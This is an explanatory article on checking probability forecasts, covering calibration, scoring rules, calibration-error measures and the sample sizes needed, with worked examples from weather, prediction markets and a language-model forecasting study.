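# Checking whether a forecasting system is as reliable as it says, and telling users how far to trust it

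## What does it mean for a forecast to be reliable?

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, from 0% to 100%, such as rain in Denver tomorrow or a patient's heart attack within ten years. Unlike a plain prediction ("it will rain"), it also shows how unsure the forecaster is. Meteorologists developed forecast verification, the comparison of forecasts with what later happened, in the late nineteenth century. Statisticians, psychologists and economists have since adopted and extended it.

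Many kinds of forecaster now publish probabilities. Weather services forecast the same few kinds of event every day, so they have very long records. Clinical models compute a patient's chance of illness or death from facts such as age and blood pressure. On prediction markets, such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Superforecasters are people researchers selected for their top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. AI forecasters are language models, usually with web search and other tools, that give probabilities for future events. People use "reliable" in several senses for all of these, and a forecaster can be reliable in one sense but not another.

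### Questions that can be settled

Nobody can check a forecast unless the question has a definite answer. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo operates driverless taxis, and "expand" could mean announcing the service in a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger. Those events may come months apart. A workable version of the question names one of them, a deadline and the source that will be used to settle the answer. Forecasting platforms call such terms "resolution criteria".

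The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a quick check, recommended in the guidelines *'Operationalizable' questions*, which is to imagine putting the question to a clairvoyant. If even the clairvoyant could not give a definite answer, as with "Will the US decline as a world power?", the question needs rewriting. But making a question more precise can make its answer less useful. A question about testing permits is easy to settle, but the answer tells a Londoner little about when to expect a ride. More generally, *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) argues that the wording of a question can largely determine how much anyone learns from the forecasts on it.

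### One outcome and many

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen. The forecast may still have been right, because events with a true 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. But the outcome is slight evidence against the 70% forecast. It was 2.7 times as likely under a rival forecast of 20% (a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.3), which is a reason to lean towards the rival but far from a refutation of the 70% forecast.

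A series of forecasts is easier to check than a single one. If ten independent events each had a 70% chance, the probability that none would happen is 0.3^10, or about six in a million, so that result would be good reason to reject the forecasts. Smaller shortfalls are harder to interpret, because five or fewer of the ten would happen about 15% of the time even if every forecast were right. These calculations also don't apply to events that affect one another or share a cause, such as ten questions about the same election. For these reasons, the verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists under the World Meteorological Organization, advises checking a set of probability forecasts together.

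### Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

The most familiar check on a series of forecasts is calibration. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, illustrates it with rain. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on about 30% of the days given a probability of about 30%, and the same holds for the other stated values. A reliability diagram plots these observed shares against the stated probabilities. The check does not require knowing the "true" probability of rain on a given day, and Dawid doubts that such a probability has a practical meaning. Two forecasters can state different probabilities for the same day and both be well calibrated.

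Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who states a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. But a farmer can't use these forecasts to choose a dry day for the harvest, because they are the same every day. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes forecasts of this kind, which repeat the historical record, as "calibrated by construction".

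The farmer needs discrimination, which means higher probabilities on days when it rains than on days when it does not. A forecaster can discriminate without being calibrated. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20% and half of those at 80% or above. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. A user who knew this record could correct for it, but no correction could make a constant 30% forecast distinguish wet days from dry ones.

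Accuracy, the closeness of forecasts to outcomes overall, depends on both properties, and a careless measure of it can mislead badly. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts the response to a tornado forecasting experiment that J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884. Of Finley's 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", 96.6% were correct. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who never forecast a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the cases. Finley correctly forecast 28 of those tornadoes and gave 72 false alarms, which shows a modest but real ability that the percentage correct does not reflect.

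### Three scores

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no events. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract it from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all forecasts. A 70% forecast costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own formula added up both sides of the question, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice those in use today.)

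The table applies the score to three imaginary forecasters in the town with 30 rainy days in 100.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days on which rain came | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% on all 100 days | 30 of 100 | 0.210 |
| Timid | 60% on 20 days, 40% on 80 days | 18 of 20, 12 of 80 | 0.188 |
| Sharp | 90% on 20 days, 15% on 80 days | 18 of 20, 12 of 80 | 0.120 |

The timid forecaster is badly calibrated but still beats the constant one, which is perfectly calibrated. The sharp forecaster sorts the days exactly as the timid one does, so its advantage over the timid forecaster comes entirely from stating the right probabilities.

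The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. When an event forecast at 99% fails to happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum, and the log score is 4.6. The log score has no maximum, and it is infinite when an event forecast at 100% fails to happen.

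The Brier score and the log score are both widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. They also warn that two sound scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Suppose 18 of 20 events happen, and one forecaster stated 99% for all of them while another stated 80%. Lower is better on both scores. The 99% forecaster narrowly wins on the Brier score, with 0.098 against 0.100, but the 80% forecaster wins on the log score, with 0.36 against 0.47, because the log score penalizes the two failures at 99% so heavily. Which forecaster is better depends on how much a confident error harms the user.

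A raw score also depends on how hard the questions were. For an event that happens 2% of the time, always stating 2% gives a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent but takes no skill. The skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with a reference forecast. For the Brier score, it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference score. A value of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the user would do better with the reference. Brier's paper includes ten actual rain forecasts that score 0.095 on today's scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and stating 30% each time would have scored 0.21, so the skill score is 1 − 0.095/0.21, or 55%.

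In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave language models questions from Polymarket without search or background information. On questions settled after June 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a Brier score of 0.183. The base rate alone scored 0.216, so the model's skill score was about 15%. The Brier score alone would not show how small this improvement was. The model dates from August 2025 and saw only the question, so the result doesn't tell us how well current AI forecasters with search perform. The choice of base rate also needs care, because one computed from the test questions themselves uses outcomes that no forecaster knew beforehand.

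### Why honesty pays under a proper score

Brier worried that forecasters would "hedge", working out which statement would score well instead of which was true. His score removes the temptation. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and states p. The score that this forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when p equals q and grows as they move further apart. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 70%, and a worse one of 0.30 if they round up to 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than one's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

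Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as an example. Under that rule, the forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Counting correct calls, as Finley did, is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%. Even the skill score is slightly improper, although Gneiting and Raftery note that for the Brier version the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

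A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to state their real beliefs, but it doesn't make those beliefs accurate. A forecaster with foolish beliefs expects to score best by stating them, and will still score badly. The incentive also depends on the forecaster wanting a good average score. Someone who wants to come first in a tournament, or to attract customers with one spectacular call, may gain by making bolder forecasts than they believe.

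### Four claims about reliability

When a forecasting system advertises its reliability, the claim usually takes one of four forms, and each calls for different evidence.

The simplest forecast is a single probability, such as "there is a 70% chance that this bill passes". Whether the bill passes is only weak evidence of whether 70% was right. The same system's record on comparable questions is more useful, but reasonable people will disagree about which questions are comparable. They could include all the system's forecasts, only those about legislation, or only those about this parliament, of which there may be four. A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases.

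An interval forecast states a range and the probability that the range will contain the answer, as in "90% likely to be between 40 and 60". The first test is coverage. Over many such forecasts, about 90% of outcomes should fall inside the range. But a forecaster can achieve this by giving extremely wide ranges nine times in ten and extremely narrow ones the tenth time. Gneiting and Raftery therefore recommend an interval score, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for a miss, so lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside, so "40 to 60" scores 20 if the answer is 55 and 80 if it is 63. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts per method, they compared three ways of making 95% intervals. All three had coverage within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%, but their average interval scores were 9.6, 10.6 and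 16.1. The method with the narrowest intervals came second, because its intervals shrank to a point just when the uncertainty was greatest.

A forecaster may also publish a calibration record, such as "when we say 70%, it happens 70% of the time". To test it, an outsider needs every forecast, proof that each was made before the outcome, and a record of how each question was settled. A chart of percentages is not enough. Brier already insisted that one must also know how often the forecaster used each probability, since a system that almost always stays close to the base rate can look well calibrated on a chart. A forecaster can also manipulate the record deliberately. If more than 70% of the events forecast at 70% have happened, giving a few near-impossible events a 70% forecast will bring the share down.

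Dawid's paper suggests a defence against both. A forecaster who believes their own probabilities should expect them to match the frequencies in any large subset of cases that a tester picks using only what was known in advance. For example, a forecaster who always says 30% will pass a test on the full record if it rains on 30% of days. But if wet weather tends to persist, it will rain on more than 30% of the days that follow a rainy day, and the forecaster will fail a test on those days. A claim of calibration is therefore supported only for the subsets in which someone has checked it.

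The last form is a comparison, such as "as accurate as experts". To check it, testers need both parties' forecasts on the same questions, made at the same time, and a proper score chosen beforehand. Gneiting and Raftery stress the first condition, because if the questions differ, a better score may only reflect easier questions. Li and colleagues therefore compare each pair of models only on questions that both answered. Even a fair comparison doesn't show whether the system is calibrated. Experts may be overconfident, and a system that equals them in accuracy can still give a 90% probability to events that happen 70% of the time.

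## How is calibration measured from a track record?

Suppose a system has made 100 forecasts on questions that are now resolved. It gave 50 events a 20% chance, and 15 happened. It gave the other 50 an 80% chance, and 35 happened. This record is small enough that a reader can calculate all the common measures of calibration by hand and see most of the ways they can be misleading.

A reliability diagram has the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. This record gives one point at 20% across and 30% up, above the diagonal, and another at 80% across and 70% up, below it. A line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which is the usual sign of overconfidence, because the "unlikely" events happened too often and the "likely" ones not often enough. A steeper line would mean that the forecasts were too cautious. If both points were above the diagonal, the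 system's probabilities would be too low in both cases. Analysts usually add a small histogram of how often the forecaster used each probability, because a point based on three forecasts is much weaker evidence than one based on 50.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts at each point:

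ECE = 0.5 × |0.30 − 0.20| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.80| = 0.10.

So the stated probabilities were off by ten percentage points on average. The ECE does not show the direction of the error. If the events had happened 10% and 90% of the time, it would still be 0.10, but the system would have been too cautious.

The calculation was easy because the system used only two probabilities. A forecaster who uses 17%, 23% and 71.5% may state each of them only once, so the analyst has to group similar forecasts into bins. The ECE then depends on the bins, even when the forecasts are equally useful. With all 100 forecasts of the example in a single bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 50%, so the ECE is zero. With two bins it is 0.10. If the forecasts differed very slightly, as 19.98% and 20.01% do, and each had its own bin, the frequency in each bin would be either 0 or 1, and the ECE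 would be about 0.38.

A survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, gives a more extreme example. A system forecasts a 50% chance for each of two equally common kinds of event, one of which always happens and the other never. Its ECE is zero. If it changes its forecasts to 50.1% for the first kind and 49.9% for the second, the ECE jumps to 0.499. Equal-width bins don't fix this, because the result then depends on the number of bins. An odd number puts both forecasts in the middle bin, while an even number puts a boundary between them.

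Real records show the same instability. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. They drew the reliability diagram for one forecasting method with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different diagrams. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike near 25%, which they attribute to a bin with few forecasts.

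ECE is also biased upward in small samples because it counts every gap as positive, so chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out. A perfectly calibrated system that made 50 forecasts at 20% and 50 at 80% would still have an expected ECE of about 0.045. If its 100 forecasts were spread evenly over ten values from 5% to 95%, the expected ECE would be about 0.10, the same as that of the overconfident system in the example. More bins mean fewer forecasts in each and therefore more chance error. The number of bins can even change which model looks better calibrated. In tests on image classifiers, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the relationship between a model's predictive quality and its measured calibration error reversed when the number of bins changed from 5 to 2,000.

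A better formula can't remove the difficulty entirely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a theorem about forecasters who may use any value in some range, however narrow. For any method of estimating the squared version of ECE, there are situations in which the average estimate is badly wrong, however much data the analyst has. The error is at least 0.125 if the range is centred on 50%. An analyst can avoid this problem by assuming that frequencies change smoothly with the forecasts. The forecaster can also help by using fewer values. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows that a low ECE can be guaranteed from data only for forecasts that move in steps, such as multiples of 10%.

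Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, an estimate that doesn't use bins. The analyst sorts the forecasts by probability, subtracts each forecast from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products. For calibrated forecasts, the products average about zero. If neighbouring forecasts are all ten points too low, they average about 0.01, the square of 0.10. On average, the method never overstates the squared ECE, but it can understate it when the error changes abruptly from one forecast to the next. Chance also affects the estimate. For 100 calibrated forecasts like those in the example, rankECE would typically be about 0.016 above or below zero, while the miscalibration in the example is 0.01.

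Finally, a forecaster can lower its ECE by making its forecasts less informative. If the system in the example had stated 50% for all 100 events, its ECE would have been zero. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, proved that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raised the error on any calibration measure known at the time, whatever the outcomes were. Training a system to minimize ECE alone would therefore push its forecasts towards the base rate.

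### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score of the example is 0.22. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted like ECE. Both gaps are 0.1, so it is 0.1², or 0.01. Discrimination is the average squared distance between the frequency in each group and the overall base rate. The frequencies are 30% and 70% and the base rate is 50%, so it is 0.2², or 0.04. It is subtracted because discrimination improves the score. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends only on the questions, and it equals the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate. The sum is 0.01 − 0.04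 + 0.25 = 0.22.

The table compares the example with two other sets of forecasts for the same 100 events.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 30% and 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 50% for every event | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasting the base rate for every event removes the calibration error but also all the discrimination, so the Brier score gets worse. The table also shows the developer that perfect calibration would improve the score by only 0.01, and that any further gain would have to come from better information about the events.

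Without the decomposition, a disappointing score is hard to interpret. The best model in the Polymarket study by Li and colleagues beat the base rate by 0.033, which is its discrimination minus its calibration error. The same difference could come from a well-calibrated model with little discrimination, or from a model with more discrimination that loses much of its advantage to overconfidence. A simple correction for overconfidence would help only the second model.

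Murphy's formula is exact when the forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities. When nearly every forecast is different, the analyst has to use bins again, and the three terms no longer add up exactly to the score.

### Slope and intercept

Fitting a curve to the individual forecasts avoids bins. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used the standard version, logistic recalibration, to study prices on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. The equation is

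logit(P) = a + b·logit(p),

where p is the stated probability, P is the frequency that the curve predicts, and logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) is the logarithm of the odds. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. Software finds the values of a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable.

In the example, the curve can pass exactly through both points. The observed frequencies of 30% and 70% have logits of −0.85 and 0.85, and the stated probabilities have logits of −1.39 and 1.39. So the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 0.85/1.39, or about 0.61.

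The slope shows whether the forecasts are too extreme or too cautious. With b = 0.61, the stated log odds have to shrink by about two fifths to match what happened. If the same pattern held for more extreme forecasts, events forecast at 95% would happen only about 86% of the time, but this record has no 95% forecasts to test that. A slope above 1 means the forecasts stay too close to 50%.

The intercept shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. It determines how often events forecast at 50% happen, which is half the time when a = 0. A system with b = 1 and a = −0.81 would overestimate every probability: its 20% events would happen 10% of the time and its 80% events 64% of the time. Le notes that the slope is easiest to interpret when the intercept is near zero. With a = −1.5 and b = 1.2, for example, the slope suggests that the forecasts are too cautious, but events forecast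 at 80% happen only 54% of the time.

Two numbers cannot describe every kind of error. If a system makes equal numbers of forecasts at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and these events happen 17%, 50%, 50% and 83% of the time, the fit gives a = 0 and b = 1.00. That looks like perfect calibration, yet the forecasts of 40% and 60% are each ten points off. Extreme forecasts are also a problem, because the logit of 0% or 100% is infinite and forecasts close to those values can dominate the fit. Le therefore used only trades at prices between 5 and 95 cents. This makes the estimates more stable but leaves out the most confident forecasts, where a mistake can seriously harm someone who relies on them.

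### Calibration without bins

The isotonic method of Dimitriadis and colleagues assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones, and it needs neither bins nor a curve of a fixed shape. The analyst sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, marks each 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and averages neighbouring values wherever they fall as the forecasts rise.

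Take five forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, with the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1.

1. The outcome at 20% is 1 and the next is 0, which is a step down. Replace both with their average, 0.5.
2. The outcome at 40% is 0, which is below 0.5. Add it to the group, so that all three forecasts now have the value 1/3.
3. The outcome at 60% is 1, which is above 1/3, so it stays as it is.

The final values are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. Statisticians call this procedure the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The reliability diagram plots the final values against the original forecasts, and each flat stretch works as a bin whose edges come from the data.

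In the 100-forecast example, the frequencies of 30% and 70% are already in the right order, so the method averages nothing and the curve passes through the same two points as before. Suppose instead that the system had split its 20% forecasts into 25 at 15%, where the event happened 9 times, and 25 at 25%, where it happened 6 times. The frequency would then fall from 36% to 24% as the forecast rose, so the method would combine the two groups into one group of 50 with a frequency of 30%.

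The method also gives a version of Murphy's decomposition that is always exact. The calibration error is how much the score improves when the final values replace the original forecasts. In the example, that is 0.22 − 0.21 = 0.01, as before. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that neither the calibration error nor the discrimination is ever negative, for the Brier score or any other proper score.

The results for Niamey show why the split is useful. The forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the world's best weather models, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant base rate. Their discrimination, 0.044, was the second best of the four methods tested, but their calibration error of 0.066 outweighed it. When they gave a chance of rain anywhere between 40% and 81%, it rained about 48% of the time. A simple statistical model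 built from past data did best, with a score of 0.206. Correcting the Centre's forecasts with the isotonic curve would have improved their score to 0.200, but that correction has the benefit of hindsight because it comes from the same 86 days.

Because the curve is fitted to the outcomes, it will usually show some calibration error even for perfectly calibrated forecasts. To account for this, Dimitriadis and colleagues add a band around the diagonal. They simulate outcomes as if every forecast probability were correct, redraw the curve many times, and mark the range that contains 90% of the curves at each point. A curve that leaves the band is evidence of miscalibration. The band assumes that the events are independent, so it will be too narrow for related questions, such as 20 about one election.

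Isotonic regression's basic assumption, that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often, can also fail. If events forecast at 15% really happen more often than events forecast at 25%, the method averages the difference away. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that isotonic regression gives worse results in such cases. An analyst can guard against this by comparing two methods, as Le did with logistic slopes and isotonic curves, which agreed. For political contracts on Kalshi, most slopes were above 1, meaning that prices were too close to 50 cents, and the isotonic curve gave an estimated frequency of 89% for contracts priced at 75 cents.

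### Measures that resist gaming

A forecaster who knows which measure the evaluator will use may try to exploit it. Researchers call a calibration measure truthful if, like a proper score, it gives the forecaster no reason to state anything but the real probabilities. The Brier score meets this condition, but it does not measure calibration alone, because it stays well above zero even for perfectly calibrated forecasts of uncertain events.

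Hartline and colleagues found a measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), that is truthful and also approaches zero for calibrated forecasts as the record grows. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, the analyst divides the forecasts into those below it and the rest. In each group, the analyst adds up the forecasts, subtracts the number of events that happened and squares the result. The analyst then adds the two squares and divides by the square of the total number of forecasts. ATB is the average of these values over all cut-offs.

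In the example, a cut-off between 20% and 80% separates the two groups. The low forecasts add up to 10 but 15 events happened, and the high forecasts add up to 40 but 35 happened. Squaring these errors gives a result of (25 + 25)/10,000 = 0.005. With any other cut-off, all the forecasts are in one group, so the errors cancel out and the result is zero. Since 60% of cut-offs fall between 20% and 80%, the ATB is 0.003.

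To see how this removes the incentive to retreat, suppose the forecaster knows that the real chances of the events are 30% and 70%. The table shows the expected errors of three strategies.

| Strategy | Expected ECE | Expected ATB |
|---|---|---|
| State 20% and 80% | 0.10 | 0.0051 |
| State the truth, 30% and 70% | 0.05 | 0.0021 |
| State 50% for every event | 0.04 | 0.0021 |

ECE gives a better score to the forecaster who hides what they know, because one large group has less chance error than two small ones. In ATB, chance adds the same 0.0021 whatever the forecasts are, so merging the groups brings no advantage. The constant forecast still ties with the truthful one here because both are calibrated, so an evaluator also needs a separate measure of discrimination.

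ATB is truthful only if the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any of the outcomes. Most forecasters learn results as they go and can use later questions to repair their record. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that no measure can completely remove the incentive to do this if it also separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts in the long run. One of their examples shows why this is true of measures that ignore the order of the forecasts. A forecaster gives the probability of heads for ten fair coin flips, then the probability of ten events that are certain to happen. Very occasionally, all ten flips come up tails, so an honest forecaster has ten forecasts of 50%, none of which came true. A dishonest forecaster can keep stating 50% for the ten certain events. That forecaster then has 20 forecasts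 of 50%, half of which came true, and looks perfectly calibrated.

This opportunity arises only about once in a thousand attempts, and it becomes exponentially rarer as the record grows. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures for which the possible gain from dishonesty shrinks almost as fast. So the theorem is not much of a practical obstacle for an evaluator who picks a suitable measure. ECE is unsuitable because a forecaster with enough easy questions later on can routinely use them to reduce the score to zero.

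### What miscalibration costs the user

A calibration error of 0.10 may be harmless to one user and expensive to another. Suppose a user can buy protection against an event for 0.25, and would lose 1 if the event happened without it. Protection is worth buying whenever the chance is above 25%. When the system states 20%, the user doesn't buy it. But these events happen 30% of the time, so going without protection costs 0.30 on average instead of 0.25. The system states 20% on half of all occasions, so the extra loss of 0.05 averages 0.025 overall. A user whose protection costs 0.50 loses nothing from the error, because 20% and 30% lead to the same decision.

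Researchers therefore look at the worst case, which is the largest average loss that miscalibration could cause any user who takes the forecasts at face value, when payoffs are between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu report that this loss is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. In the example, where the ECE is 0.1, the loss is between 0.01 and 0.20. Users can rely on the upper limit, but the range is too wide to be very useful.

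The worst-case loss itself cannot be estimated reliably from a record. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, using the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who never states the same probability twice. Since each probability has only one outcome, one can always find a rule in hindsight that would have turned every forecast into the right decision. Compared with that rule, the user seems to have lost a lot, however long the record is. So no measure can both cover every user who takes the forecasts literally and approach zero for calibrated forecasters as the record grows.

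Their solution is for users to round each forecast to a coarser grid before acting on it, so that many forecasts share the same value and the comparison with hindsight becomes fair. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), sets the grid automatically. A user who rounds in the prescribed way will lose at most four times the SCDL. In the example, if the observed frequencies are taken as the true ones, SCDL is about 0.031 with a grid of 1/32, so the average loss is at most 0.125. The error in estimating SCDL from a record shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, which they prove is close to the best possible rate.

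The guarantee covers only users who round forecasts as prescribed. A forecast between two grid points is rounded randomly to one of them, with the nearer point more likely. The guarantee also covers only losses from miscalibration, not those from poor discrimination.

Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, proved that, in general, no single measure can both protect users and resist gaming when forecasters see outcomes as they go. The conflict largely disappears if the real probabilities vary slightly at random, as they plausibly do outside artificial examples. A measure they call subsampled step calibration then comes close to achieving both. It takes random subsets of the record and, in each, finds the largest net error over the forecasts at or below any one threshold. It protects users less than SCDL does, because it guarantees only that they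 will do about as well as if they had known nothing but the base rate.

### Forecasts of quantities

Many forecasts concern a number, such as next year's inflation rate. For 90% intervals, the analyst should check the overall coverage and whether about 5% of outcomes fall above the interval and about 5% below. A forecaster whose misses are all above the interval can have 90% coverage and still be consistently too low.

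When the forecast is a full probability distribution, the analyst can check every level at once with the probability integral transform (PIT). This is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. Suppose a forecaster describes inflation with a bell curve centred on 3% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, and inflation turns out to be 4%. The forecast gave an 84% chance that inflation would be 4% or less, so the PIT value is 0.84. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values from many of them spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a histogram with ten equal-width bars has about a tenth of the values in each.

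A U-shaped histogram means too many outcomes fell in the tails, so the distributions were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident. If the stated standard deviations are half what they should be, each end bar contains about 26% of the values, and the 90% intervals contain only 59% of outcomes. A hump in the middle means the distributions were too wide. If the standard deviations are twice what they should be, each end bar contains only about 0.5% of the values, and the 90% intervals contain 99.9% of outcomes. If the values pile up on the right, the outcomes were generally higher than forecast.

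A flat histogram can hide errors that cancel out. A forecaster who gives the same year-round temperature distribution every day will have a flat histogram over a typical year, but nearly all the values will be in the upper half in July and in the lower half in January. Even without such errors, a flat histogram doesn't show that the forecasts are precise enough to be useful.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Calibration has to come first because anyone can state a narrow interval, whether or not the outcome is likely to fall inside it. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, judge sharpness by whether the prediction intervals are shorter on average than those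 of a naive forecast. If two forecasters both achieve 90% coverage for tomorrow's temperature, the one whose intervals are 4 degrees wide is better than the one whose intervals are 25 degrees wide.

For the 100 yes-or-no forecasts, stating 20% and 80% is sharpest but overconfident, and stating 50% every time is calibrated but not sharp at all. Stating 30% and 70% is best by the same principle, because it is the sharpest of the three sets that is also calibrated. The principle gives less guidance when no forecaster is exactly calibrated, because it doesn't specify how much miscalibration a user should accept for sharper forecasts. A proper score settles that question, since it takes account of both.

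## How many settled forecasts does a check need?

In the previous section's record of 100 forecasts, only 35 of the 50 events given an 80% chance happened. But a system whose 80% forecasts were exactly right would sometimes do this badly by chance, so the analyst has to work out how often.

### What 50 forecasts can show

A confidence interval gives the range of true frequencies that fit a record reasonably well. For 35 out of 50, the 95% interval runs from 56% to 81%. It comes from the Wilson method, explained in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The formula is

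[f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where f is the observed frequency, n is the number of forecasts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Since the interval includes 80%, this group alone does not refute the system's claim. An exact calculation agrees. If each event really had an 80% chance, 35 or fewer of the 50 would happen about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold.

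The events given a 20% chance are also evidence, because the system was in effect 80% confident that each would not happen. It was right on 35 of the 50. Across both groups, it was right on 70 of 100 forecasts at 80% confidence. A calibrated system would average 80, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so the result is 2.5 standard deviations too low (z = −2.5). Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large only about 1% of the time, so the full record does refute the claim. The size of the problem is much less certain, because the calibration slope of 0.61 has a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.92, which covers both severe and slight overconfidence.

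Pooling can also hide errors. If the 20% events had happened 30% of the time and the 80% events 90% of the time, the system would have been right 35 + 45 = 80 times out of 100. The pooled test would show no error, although every forecast was ten points too low. The analyst should therefore decide how to pool before seeing the outcomes.

### Planning the sample

A record that passes a test may simply be too short to fail it. Suppose events given 80% really happen 70% of the time. With 50 such forecasts, a one-sided 5% test, which looks for errors in one direction and wrongly rejects at most 5% of calibrated systems, would detect the problem only 43% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test and usually aim for 80%. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for the number of forecasts, which for 80% power is

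n = [(1.645√(p(1 − p)) + 0.842√(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²,

where p is the stated probability and q is the true frequency.

| Stated probability | True frequency | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | about 70 |
| 80% | 70% | about 110 |
| 80% | 75% | about 420 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 |

Halving the error from ten points to five roughly quadruples the sample needed. The figures are approximate, and a correction on the same page would add 10 forecasts to the first row and 100 to the fourth. They also apply to a single stated probability, so if a system uses ten different values, each one checked separately needs its own sample.

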